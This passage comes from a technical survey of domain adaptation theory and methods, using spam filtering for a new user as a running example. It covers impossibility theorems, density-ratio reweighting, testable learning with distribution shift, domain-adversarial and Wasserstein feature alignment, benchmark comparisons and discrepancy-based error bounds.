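For some labelled source domains and distributions of target inputs, no learner can guarantee low target error without target labels. Whatever the learner, and however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it receives, there is a target labelling function for which its target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

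In both theorems, f satisfies covariate shift. The first also has λ at most ε, so covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee success if the divergence can be large. The second instead has d_HΔH at most ε, so adding a small divergence to covariate shift does not guarantee success if λ can be large. The first theorem requires a set of inputs on which the filters' spam regions are nested, with at least three different regions. Threshold filters and linear classifiers meet this condition. The second theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension over infinitely many inputs.

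Every learner fails on the same source domain and target inputs, at every sample size. Only the labels of the target inputs depend on the learner, m and n.

Both proofs use two labellings, g and g′, that agree with the source labels on all source mail and disagree with each other on all target mail. For the second theorem, let g mark every even score as spam and g′ mark none. The learner receives labelled odd scores and unlabelled even scores. This data is the same under g and g′, so the learner returns the same filter. Each prediction on an even score is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the filter's two target errors add up to 1 and at least one of them is ½ or more. This holds for every pair of samples, so at least one of the labellings gives an error of ½ or more with probability at least ½, and we take that labelling as f.

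For a learner that trains only on the source, f is g, and λ is close to 1. A learner that reversed the source labels would succeed under g but fail under g′, where λ = 0 and any sensible method works. The theorems are therefore worst-case claims about families of problems and do not identify a single problem on which every learner fails. The difficulty remains even without an adversary, because if g and g′ are equally likely, every learner's expected target error is exactly ½.

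The HΔH bound guarantees a small gap between source and target error when the divergence and λ are both small. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition and is redundant when both hold. They call both conditions necessary, but a learner can succeed without them. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's threshold example, target error is at most twice source error despite a large divergence. The theorems show that if either condition is dropped, the remaining assumptions can't guarantee low target error.

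### When reweighting helps and when it hurts

An obvious way to use unlabelled target mail in training is to reweight the source mail. The provider weights each source email so that the weighted source mail resembles the target mail, then picks the filter with the lowest weighted error. Ben-David and colleagues use two examples to show that reweighting can make learning succeed or make it fail.

In both examples, the current users' scores are uniform on [0, 1]. Their mail is legitimate if its score is between 0.85 and 0.95, and spam otherwise. The new user's scores are uniform on [0.95, 1]. All of the new user's mail is spam in the first example and legitimate in the second. Filters again mark emails with scores below a threshold.

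Without weights, the best threshold is 0.85. It misclassifies only the 5% of source mail that scores above 0.95, and it marks none of the new user's mail as spam. Reweighting leaves only the source emails above 0.95, which are all spam, so the best threshold becomes 1 and the filter marks everything the new user receives as spam.

| | New user's mail is all spam | New user's mail is all legitimate |
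|---|---|---|
| ½ d_HΔH | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Target error without weights | 1 | 0 |
| Target error with weights | 0 | 1 |

The provider's data are the same in both cases, so nothing in them could tell it whether to reweight.

Reweighting removes the divergence in both examples, but it also changes λ, which now compares the target with the reweighted source. λ falls from 0.10 to 0 in the first example and rises from 0.05 to 1 in the second. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that reweighting can increase λ arbitrarily and that the learner cannot observe the increase.

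The second example violates covariate shift because scores above 0.95 have different labels in the two domains. To prove their first theorem, Ben-David and colleagues avoid this by putting the source only on the odd points of a fine grid above 0.95 and the target only on the even points. Covariate shift then holds in both examples, λ is still small, and the two labellings of the even points serve as g and g′.

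### Bounded density ratios

Covariate shift becomes much more useful if the source covers everything that the target contains. Let w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) be the density ratio, which says how many times likelier an email is in the target than in the source. If both domains share the labelling function f, then

E_S[ w(x) |h(x) − f(x)| ] = E_T |h(x) − f(x)| = ε_T(h)

because multiplying by w(x) replaces each email's source probability with its target probability. A labelled source holdout can therefore estimate target error with no target labels, and neither λ nor a hypothesis class is involved. If w(x) never exceeds some number B, it also follows that ε_T(h) ≤ B·ε_S(h). In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example B = 2, which is where the factor of two comes from.

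Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. In the first reweighting example, w is 20 for scores above 0.95 and 0 elsewhere. Only about 500 of the 10,000 held-out source emails have nonzero weight, so the Hoeffding margin is 6.1 percentage points instead of 1.4. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that reweighted estimates have high variance and are unavailable when the source does not cover the target, which is typical of high-dimensional problems.

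Ben-David and colleagues reply that their examples would hardly change if the source gave a tiny probability to every target point. With any fixed probability, a large enough source sample would contain labels for all the even scores. But the probability can be as small as we like, so no single sample size works for every problem, and a guarantee needs a fixed limit on B.

Even a limit of B = 2 may not be enough, because the provider must work out which source emails resemble the target. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows. Suppose there are N possible emails. The current users receive all of them equally often, and the new user receives only half of them, also equally often. All of the new user's emails have one label, and the other half have the opposite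 label. H contains only two filters, one that marks every email and one that marks none.

One of these filters is perfect for the new user, and a single target label would show which. The HΔH-divergence is 0 because the two filters disagree on all mail in both domains. But each filter errs on half of the source mail, so ε_T ≤ 2ε_S gives only ε_T ≤ 1. Without a target label, the provider has to find an email that appears in both samples and use its source label. As in the birthday problem, this takes on the order of √N emails.

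Ben-David and Urner's theorem requires the two samples together to contain at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) emails, where N is the number of possible emails, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If N is a trillion and ε = δ = 0.1, the minimum is about 775,000 emails.

We could also assume that similar emails have the same label. If the inputs are points in a d-dimensional unit cube and the labelling function is L-Lipschitz, the minimum number of emails becomes √((L + 1)^d (1 − 2(ε + δ))). For L = 3 and d = 50, this is about 9 × 10¹⁴.

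Ben-David and Urner also have a positive result, in which most of the data can be unlabelled target emails. Their method divides the cube into small boxes, discards every source email whose box contains no target email, and picks the filter that best fits the rest. It works if the source gives the relevant regions at least half of their target probability, emails with different labels are separated by a large enough margin, and H contains a filter that separates them. The number of source labels needed then depends on the VC dimension roughly as in ordinary learning. But the number of unlabelled target emails needed grows with the number of boxes. For a margin of 0.1, there are 225 boxes in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in ten.

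### Learners that may refuse

Instead of assuming that the target resembles the source, a learner can test for it. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) introduced in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner receives labelled source samples and unlabelled target samples, and then either returns a filter or rejects. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

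- Soundness: if it accepts, the filter's target error is at most ε when λ = 0. When λ is larger, the limit is a constant times λ, plus ε.
- Completeness: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. The target distribution may be anything, but the algorithms require an assumption about the source distribution, for example that it is Gaussian.

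For threshold filters, a test can work as follows. Suppose that some threshold is correct in both domains, so λ = 0, and that the source labels place it between 0.49 and 0.51. The provider counts the new user's emails with scores in that range. If only 1% of the target distribution lies there, any threshold in the range has a target error of at most 1%, however different the two distributions are elsewhere. If much of the new user's mail lies there, the learner rejects. The method extends to linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. It can fail for linear classifiers in general, because when the boundary is far from the source data, every source email may have the same label, and the labels then give almost no information about the boundary's direction.

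A more general method by Klivans and colleagues compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of x₁x₂ or of x₁²x₃. The learner estimates all moments up to some degree on the target sample and rejects if any is far from its source value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p to the source labels, written as +1 and −1, and classifies emails by the sign of p.

This works if the true rule f has sandwiching polynomials: two low-degree polynomials with p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every possible x and a small average squared gap between them on the source. Since f lies between them,

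(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)²

The right-hand side is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If those moments match between source and target, and the average is small on the source, it is also small on the target. Whenever the sign of p is wrong, (p − f)² is at least 1, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate. The sandwich must hold for every x because the target may contain inputs that the source never produces.

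The number of moments grows quickly with the degree. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2, 4.6 million up to degree 4 and 5 × 10¹³ up to degree 10.

### What acceptance guarantees

A TDS learner deals with the first impossibility theorem by rejecting when the distributions differ too much, but it cannot avoid the second. Suppose the new user's inputs have the same distribution as the current users', but all labels are reversed. The learner receives the same data as if nothing had changed, so completeness requires it to accept. If it is accurate when nothing has changed, it is wrong about nearly all of the new user's mail. Since λ = 1 here, Klivans and colleagues conclude that a guarantee must grow at least in proportion to λ.

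Their moment-matching guarantee is much weaker than that minimum. It bounds target error by 32λ + ε, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3%. Later work, including the 2024 paper on discrepancy testing by Chandrasekaran, Klivans and others, reduced this bound to the sum of λ, the lowest source error in H, and ε.

Stavropoulos removes the source error as well. The method looks for a filter h with a small shift multiaccuracy error, defined as

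SMAE(h) = sup_{h′∈H} ( Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − ε_S(h′) )

If SMAE(h) is small, h disagrees with each h′ on target mail at most slightly more often than h′ is wrong on source mail. Applying the definition to h*, the filter with the smallest joint error, shows that h disagrees with h* on target mail at a rate of at most ε_S(h*) + SMAE(h). Adding the target error of h* gives ε_T(h) ≤ λ + SMAE(h).

Target labels affect λ but not the SMAE, so the learner can try to reduce the SMAE directly. The filter may have to be randomised, meaning it sometimes gives the same email different labels. If the domains are identical and the best filter errs on 5% of mail, the guarantee is 10% plus ε, which is lower than the previous 15% plus ε but still twice the best possible error.

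### Classes and costs

The first TDS algorithms handled only classification. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) give the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks that predict numbers. Comparing all moments would take too long, so they build a smaller set of features from source and target samples together and compare the average products of those features between the domains. They assume nothing about the target inputs, but they prove that some assumption limiting the size of the target labels is necessary.

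The results in the table are for d features, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. "Random bits" means every combination of yes/no features is equally likely in the source.

| Rule to learn | Source inputs | λ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian) | Any | Time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Linear | Gaussian | 0 | Time d^O(log 1/ε) |
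| Linear | Gaussian or random bits | Any | Time d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | Any | Time d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Sigmoid network with one hidden layer | Bounded, with a further condition on the tails of polynomials | Any | Time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the label bound |
| Monotone rule | Random bits | 0 | At least 2^(0.04d) samples |
| Convex region | Gaussian | 0 | At least 2^(0.04d) samples |

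Allowing a nonzero λ can greatly increase running time. For general linear classifiers with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the time is about 40,000 steps if λ = 0 and 10²⁰⁰ steps otherwise, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. Stavropoulos shows that under the stronger SMAE requirement, part of this increase is unavoidable for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. These algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε), or about 10²⁰ steps by the same rough estimate.

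A monotone rule is one where adding a feature, such as a suspicious link, can never turn spam into legitimate mail. With 1,000 features, the minimum sample is about a trillion emails from one domain or the other. Without distribution shift, monotone rules and convex regions can be learned from far fewer samples. Stavropoulos explains the difference using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels. If m samples are enough to make this complexity small, then TDS learning needs at most m times a polynomial in 1/ε, and at least about √m. Ordinary learning from a known input distribution can need far fewer.

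None of these source distributions describes email. Klivans and colleagues point out that the learner can test the assumption about the source too, for linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin.

### Abstaining on single emails

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the two input distributions are identical. A new user's mail always differs somewhat from everyone else's, so a learner that rejects any difference would be useless to the provider. Goel (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, notes that earlier algorithms either needed computationally hard subroutines or could reject after a tiny shift. The paper gives TDS algorithms that tolerate moderate shifts.

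The same paper gives the first efficient algorithms for PQ learning, an older model in which the learner can abstain on individual emails. A PQ learner returns a filter h and a selector s that decides which emails the filter should classify. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the best guarantee so far. Write λ_S and λ_T for the source and target errors of h*, so that λ = λ_S + λ_T. The selector rejects at most a fraction η of source mail, and the probability that a target email is both accepted and misclassified is at most

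λ_T + (1/η)(λ_S + min_{h′∈H} ε_S(h′)) + ε

For example, if the best filter errs on 1% of the mail in each domain and η = 10%, the limit is 21% plus ε. Allowing η = 20% lowers it to 11% plus ε. Some trade-off is unavoidable, since in some simple cases the error or the rejection rate must be of order √λ_S, which is 10% here.

The limit on rejections, η, applies only to source mail. If the new user's mail is all in German and the source contains no German mail, the selector may reject every message. In general, the share of target mail the selector rejects can exceed η by up to ½ d₁.

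The 2026 algorithm builds the selector by first training a filter on the source. It then looks for a polynomial whose average over the emails marked as spam is much larger in the target than in the source, rejects the emails on which that polynomial is largest, and repeats. It does the same for the unmarked emails. Each round removes a much larger share of target mail than of source mail, so the source rejection rate stays low.

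This method needs only a small average gap between the sandwiching polynomials, rather than a small average squared gap, so it is much faster for some classes. One such class is rules with s alternatives, each a list of conditions (for example, "a link and an unknown sender, or an attachment and no subject"). When the source inputs are random bits and the error and rejection rate are constant, the running time falls from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s). For a million alternatives, the exponent drops from about 1,000 to about 190, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms.

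## Does making the two domains look alike lower target error?

Instead of measuring the divergence and rejecting when it is high, the provider can try to reduce it. A feature extractor g, usually a neural network, turns each email x into a list of numbers g(x), known as its features or its representation. A classifier h then labels the email from those numbers alone. The HΔH bound holds for features just as it does for emails:

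ε_T(h∘g) ≤ ε_S(h∘g) + ½ d_HΔH(g) + λ_g

Here h∘g is the complete filter, d_HΔH(g) is the divergence between source and target features, and λ_g is the lowest joint error of any classifier in H that takes only the features as input.

In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues stated their theorem for a fixed representation and assumed that λ_g would be small for any reasonable one. Under that assumption, a good representation is one with low source error and low divergence. They suggested learning one from data by minimising a combination of the two, and much of the field has since done so.

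### The part-of-speech test

Their evidence came from the program that learned to label words in financial news and then labeled words in biomedical abstracts. Besides the full feature set and the random compression, they tested structural correspondence learning, an earlier method by Blitzer and coauthors. It picks "pivot" features common in both kinds of text and describes every other feature by how often it occurs with each pivot. For example, if "the previous word is *the*" is a pivot, nouns from finance and biology get similar descriptions because both often follow *the*.

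| Representation | Training loss, financial news | Estimated H-divergence | Error, biomedical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three million features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| 200 random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The third representation has a low loss and the lowest divergence, and it also has the lowest target error, as the theory suggests. The other two fit the theory less well. The random combinations have a much smaller sum of loss and divergence than the full feature set, yet their target error is more than twice as high. Ben-David and colleagues reverse this comparison in their text, writing that the random combinations gave much lower error rates than the full feature set.

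### Domain-adversarial networks

In 2016, Ganin and coauthors published the best-known method of this kind, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It adds a domain classifier q, which receives the same features as h. The worse the best domain classifier does, the lower the estimated H-divergence, so the feature extractor learns to make q fail:

min over g, h of [ L_label(g, h) − μ · min over q of L_domain(g, q) ]

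L_label is the classifier's average loss on labelled source emails, L_domain is the domain classifier's average loss on emails from both domains, and μ sets how much alignment counts. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source emails and unlabelled target emails, and compute their features.
2. Adjust h to reduce the label loss on the source emails.
3. Adjust q to reduce the domain loss on all the emails.
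4. Adjust g to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

A gradient reversal layer between g and q lets ordinary training software do all of this in one pass. It leaves the features unchanged on the way to q but multiplies the gradient by −μ on the way back to g. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, phase in μ over the first 500 steps to avoid instability.

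A domain classifier's failure to tell the domains apart is even weaker evidence of similarity here than with fixed features, because the feature extractor was trained to make that particular classifier fail.

### The Wasserstein variant

Shen and colleagues point out that DANN can stall. If the domain classifier separates the two sets of features perfectly, moving the features slightly hardly changes its loss, so g receives almost no gradient. They replace the domain classifier with a "critic", a network q whose output can be any real number, and use it to estimate W₁ between the features through the dual form:

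min over g, h of { L_label(g, h) + μ · max over q of [ E_S q(g(x)) − E_T q(g(x)) − γP(q) ] }

The critic should be 1-Lipschitz, so the penalty P(q) is the average of (slope − 1)², where slope is the length of the critic's gradient. Shen and colleagues compute it at the source features, at the target features and at random points on the lines between them, with γ = 10. For every batch, they train the critic for five steps, then hold it fixed while adjusting h to reduce the label loss and g to reduce both the label loss and the estimated W₁, without the penalty. W₁ still provides a useful gradient when the two sets of features are far apart, but estimating it takes more time than training DANN's domain classifier.

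The Wasserstein bound contains 2K·W₁, but this objective contains W₁ without K. As a result, g can lower the objective by dividing all its features by 100 while h multiplies them by 100, which changes neither the predictions nor the bound.

Shen and colleagues tested both methods on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, using each of the 12 ordered pairs as source and target. Average target accuracy was 77.84% for training on the source alone, 80.74% for DANN and 82.43% for the Wasserstein method. CORAL, which matches only the covariances of the features, reached 82.16%. The Wasserstein method gained eight points when moving from books to electronics, but only 0.4 from kitchen goods to electronics.

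These figures are each method's best results from a search over settings. A provider without target labels could not have known which settings were best.

### Aligned features with opposite labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that target error can be 1 even when the domains are perfectly aligned and source error is 0. Suppose the current users' scores are uniform on [−1, 0], and their mail is spam if its score is above −½. The new user's scores are uniform on [1, 2], and this user's mail is spam if its score is below 3/2. H contains the filters that mark mail as spam when its score is within some interval. The filter that uses the interval from −½ to 3/2 is correct in both domains, so λ = 0.

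Now let g add 1 to the current users' scores and subtract 1 from the new user's. Both sets of features are then uniform on [0, 1], so any divergence between them is 0. But the current users' spam now lies above ½, and the new user's spam lies below it. Any label a classifier gives to a feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Source and target error add up to 1 for every classifier, so λ_g = 1, and a classifier that makes no source errors misclassifies all of the new user's mail. Without alignment, every interval filter with no source errors has a target error of at most ½.

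A different feature extractor would have worked. Let g still add 1 to the current users' scores, but turn each of the new user's scores x into 2 − x. The features are again uniform on [0, 1], and this time spam lies above ½ in both domains, so λ_g = 0. Both extractors allow a source error of 0 and have a divergence of 0, so neither DANN's objective nor the Wasserstein one gives any reason to prefer the second. (The impossibility theorems rest on the same kind of ambiguity.)

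Zhao and colleagues also propose an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling functions. They conclude that, under covariate shift, matching the distributions and achieving a low source error is enough for a low target error. However, their proof treats the true labelling function as a member of H, which the theorem does not require. The example of odd and even scores shows that the bound can fail without that assumption. A single rule labels all of that mail, so the label term is 0. The filter that marks nothing has a source error of 0 and the divergence is 1/6, so the bound is 1/6, but the filter's target error is 1.

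### When label frequencies differ

Alignment can also conflict with accuracy because spam is more common in one domain than in the other. For any feature extractor and classifier, Zhao and colleagues prove that

ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) )²

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, in bits, of the two distributions from their equal mixture.

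The proof bounds the distance between the true source labels and the true target labels by the sum of three distances. The distance between the true source labels and the filter's source predictions is at most √ε_S, and the distance between its target predictions and the true target labels is at most √ε_T. The distance between the source and target predictions is at most the distance between the source and target features, because the predictions depend only on the features.

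For the inboxes with 17% and 67% spam, the distance between the label distributions is 0.44. If the features match perfectly, the source and target errors therefore add up to at least ½ × 0.44², or about 9.8%.

A simpler argument gives a much higher minimum. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the filter must mark the same share of mail as spam in both. If it marks 30%, it errs on at least 13% of source mail and 37% of target mail. Whatever share it marks, the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the domains' spam rates, which is 67 − 17 = 50 percentage points. Without any adaptation, the filter that misses 10% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail has error rates that add up to only 9.5 points.

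Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to recognise digits in three image collections, MNIST, USPS and SVHN. The digit frequencies differ somewhat between collections. In four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline became stronger when they made the frequencies differ more, in one case by removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source.

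This supports their explanation, but they go too far when they write that further alignment and source training "will only increase the target error" if label frequencies differ. The theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the source and target errors, so target error can fall until the sum reaches that minimum, and it did fall in the first iterations.

### The term that training changes

For a fixed g, λ_g is a constant and the bound is correct. During training g changes, so λ_g changes too, and the provider cannot tell from unlabelled target mail whether it is rising. The training objective includes only the two terms that the provider can estimate, and leaves out λ_g.

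We could instead apply the bound to complete filters h∘g. Then λ is the joint error of the best network the provider could have trained, which does not change during training and may well be small. But the divergence is then between the emails themselves, relative to every such network, and aligning the features does not reduce it. So alignment either lowers the divergence at the risk of raising λ, or changes neither term.

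The rise in λ_g also happens outside constructed examples. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Chen and coauthors that the optimal joint error is much higher on DANN's features than on those of a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network.

### Aligning classes and correcting frequencies

Some methods respond by aligning each class separately, so that source spam matches target spam. The target data has no labels, so these methods use the model's own guesses, called pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues train the feature extractor to bring emails of the same class together, whichever domain they come from, and to push different classes apart. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues also led them to resample the data so that every class is equally common.

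Their theoretical support for this is weak. Their bound replaces λ with 2ε_U(h), where ε_U is the error on an equal mixture of the two domains. If both domains share one labelling rule, 2ε_U(h) equals ε_S(h) + ε_T(h), so the target error appears on both sides of the inequality. A second version measures ε_U with pseudo-labels but adds the pseudo-labels' error rate on the target, which is also unknown.

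Class alignment is still sensible if most of the pseudo-labels are correct at the start. In Zhao and colleagues' example, all the pseudo-labels would be wrong, yet the two classes would look perfectly aligned.

Differences in label frequency are easier to correct, as long as spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. Suppose the filter catches 90% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail on held-out source emails, and marks 60.6% of the new user's mail as spam. If p is the new user's share of spam, then 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.606, which gives p = 0.67. Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed estimates of this kind in 2018. The provider can then weight the source emails so that 67% of them are spam, and alignment no longer forces the errors up. If the new user's spam is different, the filter may not catch 90% of it, which would make the estimate wrong.

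*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives an example of alignment without a correction. If pneumonia is common in one hospital and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in another, alignment may match images of one disease with images of the other. The paper assumes several labelled sources and no target samples, so its method can use true labels to make the average prediction for each class agree across the sources. The method deliberately avoids aligning the inputs. The paper's bound still contains a joint error that involves the unseen target.

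### Controlled comparisons

Papers that introduce a new method usually report that it beats the older ones. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou et al., 2024) compared 20 simpler methods on simulated data and on 51 real source-target pairs, choosing every method's settings without target labels. Six of the methods map source data onto target data in a fixed feature space. The table shows their accuracy on four of the datasets.

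| Data | No adaptation | Six mapping methods | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, each class moves | 0.66 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.82 |
| Simulated, label frequencies change | 0.85 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.93 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | 0.59 | 0.73–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.70 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.73 |

The first two rows agree with the theory, since mapping works well when the classes move and does serious harm when only their frequencies change. On Amazon reviews, where Lalou and colleagues also report a change in label frequencies, no mapping method beats doing nothing. The reviews had already passed through a language model, and even training on target labels would have gained only three points. Shen and colleagues ran a different experiment, which used word counts and two classes instead of four.

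Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, did a similar comparison for deep networks that classify images. They first had to standardise the training code, because published implementations gave different accuracies even with all adaptation switched off. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, four adaptation methods of different kinds gave these target accuracies:

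| Task | No adaptation | Four adaptation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Photos to clip art | 41.5% | 42.4–50.8% |
| Bird photos to bird drawings | 50.2% | 59.8–62.9% |
| Places in the US to places in Asia | 34.6% | 26.9–33.0% |

All four methods lowered accuracy on the third task. Switching the pretraining data to photos of places raised accuracy on that task to 42.0% without adaptation, but the four methods again lowered it.

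Kalluri and colleagues also found that using only a quarter of the unlabelled target images usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In Ben-David and colleagues' theory, more target data gives a better bound on target error, but does not imply that the actual error will fall. The finding is therefore consistent with the theory, although Kalluri and colleagues present it as a conflict.

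### Alignment on pretrained models

The benefit of adaptation shrinks as the underlying network improves. In adapting from photos to clip art, Kalluri and colleagues found that the best method raised accuracy by a relative 20% with a ResNet-50, but by only 7% with Swin, a newer design of about the same size. Swin reached 55.5% accuracy without any adaptation, compared with 54.5% for the best adapted ResNet-50. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, cite similar results by Kim and coauthors, in which the best pretraining, using no target data, beat the best adaptation methods.

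More recent results support the same conclusion. In *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (2025), fine-tuning the last block or all of ResNet-50 gave lower target accuracy than training only a classifier on its frozen features.

*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) introduces an alignment method whose advantage is clearest when the network is trained from scratch. With pretrained weights and a single source domain, it scores below ViT-B, a standard vision transformer.

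Tran and colleagues tested alignment on text. They froze several pretrained language models and trained a small network on top of them to classify product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The target domains were film reviews and financial news. Scores are F1 averaged over the two classes.

On film reviews, adding DANN or an MMD penalty raised the score by at most 0.003 and sometimes lowered it by up to 0.020. On financial news, the smallest general-purpose model improved from 0.309 to 0.637 with both penalties together, but FinBERT, which was pretrained on financial text, fell from 0.902 to 0.796 with DANN. Tran and colleagues suggest that alignment helps a model that has learned little about the target domain and can erase useful knowledge from one that has already learned a lot about it.

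That is plausible, but the financial test set has only 93 sentences, and most results come from a single run. The starting score of 0.309 is also suspiciously low, since labeling every sentence positive would score about 0.38.

Some newer methods use a pretrained model as a guide instead of matching the two domains directly. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) aligns the features of each domain separately with those of DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. *COSMO* (2026) adapts with guidance from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and needs no source data during adaptation. It reaches 88.4% on Office-Home and 92.0% on VisDA-C, two common image benchmarks. These scores are 1.3 and 1.1 points higher than those of the best methods that use source data with the same underlying network.

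### Choosing settings without target labels

A provider that wants to try alignment still has to choose a method, a value of μ and a time to stop training. Lalou and colleagues compared several ways to make these choices without target labels. Circular validation tracked target accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.71. It adapts a model from source to target, labels the target data with that model, adapts back to the source using those labels, and checks the result against the true source labels.

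Even so, circular validation scores close to 1 occurred with target accuracies anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Zhao and colleagues' example shows how this can happen. The wrongly aligned filter mislabels all of the new user's mail, but adapting back reverses the mistake and recovers every source label. The score is therefore perfect, although the target error is 1.

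## Can the bounds be made tight enough for real networks?

The HΔH bound must hold for every filter in H, so its divergence term comes from the pair of filters whose disagreement rate changes most between the domains. The provider installs only one filter, and that pair may not include it. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example (source scores uniform on [0, 2], target scores uniform on [0, 1], correct threshold 0.5), one filter in the pair marks all of the new user's mail as spam and the other marks none. The bound is therefore 50.1% for a filter whose target error is at most 0.2%.

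### Comparing with the best filter in each domain

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, first extended the divergence to other measures of error. Let L_S(h, h′) be the average loss between the outputs of two models on source inputs, and L_T(h, h′) the same average on target inputs. The discrepancy distance is

disc(D_S, D_T) = max_{h,h′∈H} | L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′) |

If the loss is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, this equals ½ d_HΔH. With the loss |y − y′|, it also applies to models that predict numbers.

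They then rearranged the bound. Let h_S be the model in H with the lowest source error and h_T the one with the lowest target error. Their Theorem 8 is

L_T(h, f_T) ≤ L_T(h_T, f_T) + L_S(h, h_S) + disc(D_S, D_T) + L_S(h_S, h_T)

We can prove the bound by first applying the triangle inequality to h, h_T and f_T in the target domain. This leaves L_T(h, h_T), which exceeds L_S(h, h_T) by at most the discrepancy. A second triangle inequality, in the source domain, splits L_S(h, h_T) at h_S. (The printed proof takes another route and ends with L_T(h_S, h_T) in place of the last term.) The loss must obey the triangle inequality, which rules out squared error. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

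The new bound is tighter when one filter is best in both domains. In the earlier case, where nothing shifts and the best filter errs on 5% of mail, the HΔH bound for that filter is 15% because it includes the same 5% three times. Theorem 8 gives exactly 5%, since the filter's disagreement with itself and the discrepancy are both 0.

Mansour and colleagues call the two bounds incomparable in general, and a simple example shows that the older one can be tighter. Suppose German messages make up 30% of the current users' mail and 1% of the new user's. H contains two filters that give opposite labels to German mail and agree on all other mail. The first is always right for the current users, and the second for the new user. If the provider installs the first filter, the target error is 1%. The discrepancy is 0.29 and λ is 0.01, so the HΔH bound is 30%. Theorem 8 gives 59%, because h_S and h_T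 disagree on 30% of source mail.

For kernel methods such as support vector machines, the same paper bounds how much the provider's model can differ from the one it would have trained on labelled target data. If the true target rule belongs to H and also labels the source sample correctly, the two models' losses on any email differ by at most κσ√(disc/r), where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples, r is the regularisation strength, and κ and σ are constants of the kernel and the loss. With κ = σ = 1 and a discrepancy of 0.04, the bound is 0.2 for r = 1 but 2 for r = 0.01, so it is useful mainly for heavily regularised models.

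### Fixing the installed filter

The proof of the HΔH bound uses the divergence only once, to compare the provider's filter h with h*, the filter that has the smallest joint error. The provider knows h, so only the other member of the pair has to range over H:

disc_h(D_S, D_T) = sup_{h′∈H} [ ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′) ]

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc_h(D_S, D_T) + λ

Zhang and coauthors introduced a divergence of this kind in 2019, called the margin disparity discrepancy. Their version uses a loss that also penalises predictions made by only a narrow margin. The version shown here, which uses error rates, is from Stavropoulos. It has no absolute value because only an increase in disagreement from source to target can raise the target error.

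In the example of scores shifted by 0.2, centring the divergence on h lowers the bound for a threshold of 0 from 0.7 to 0.5. The true error at that threshold is 0.3. The bounds for thresholds of 0.6 and 1.2 do not change.

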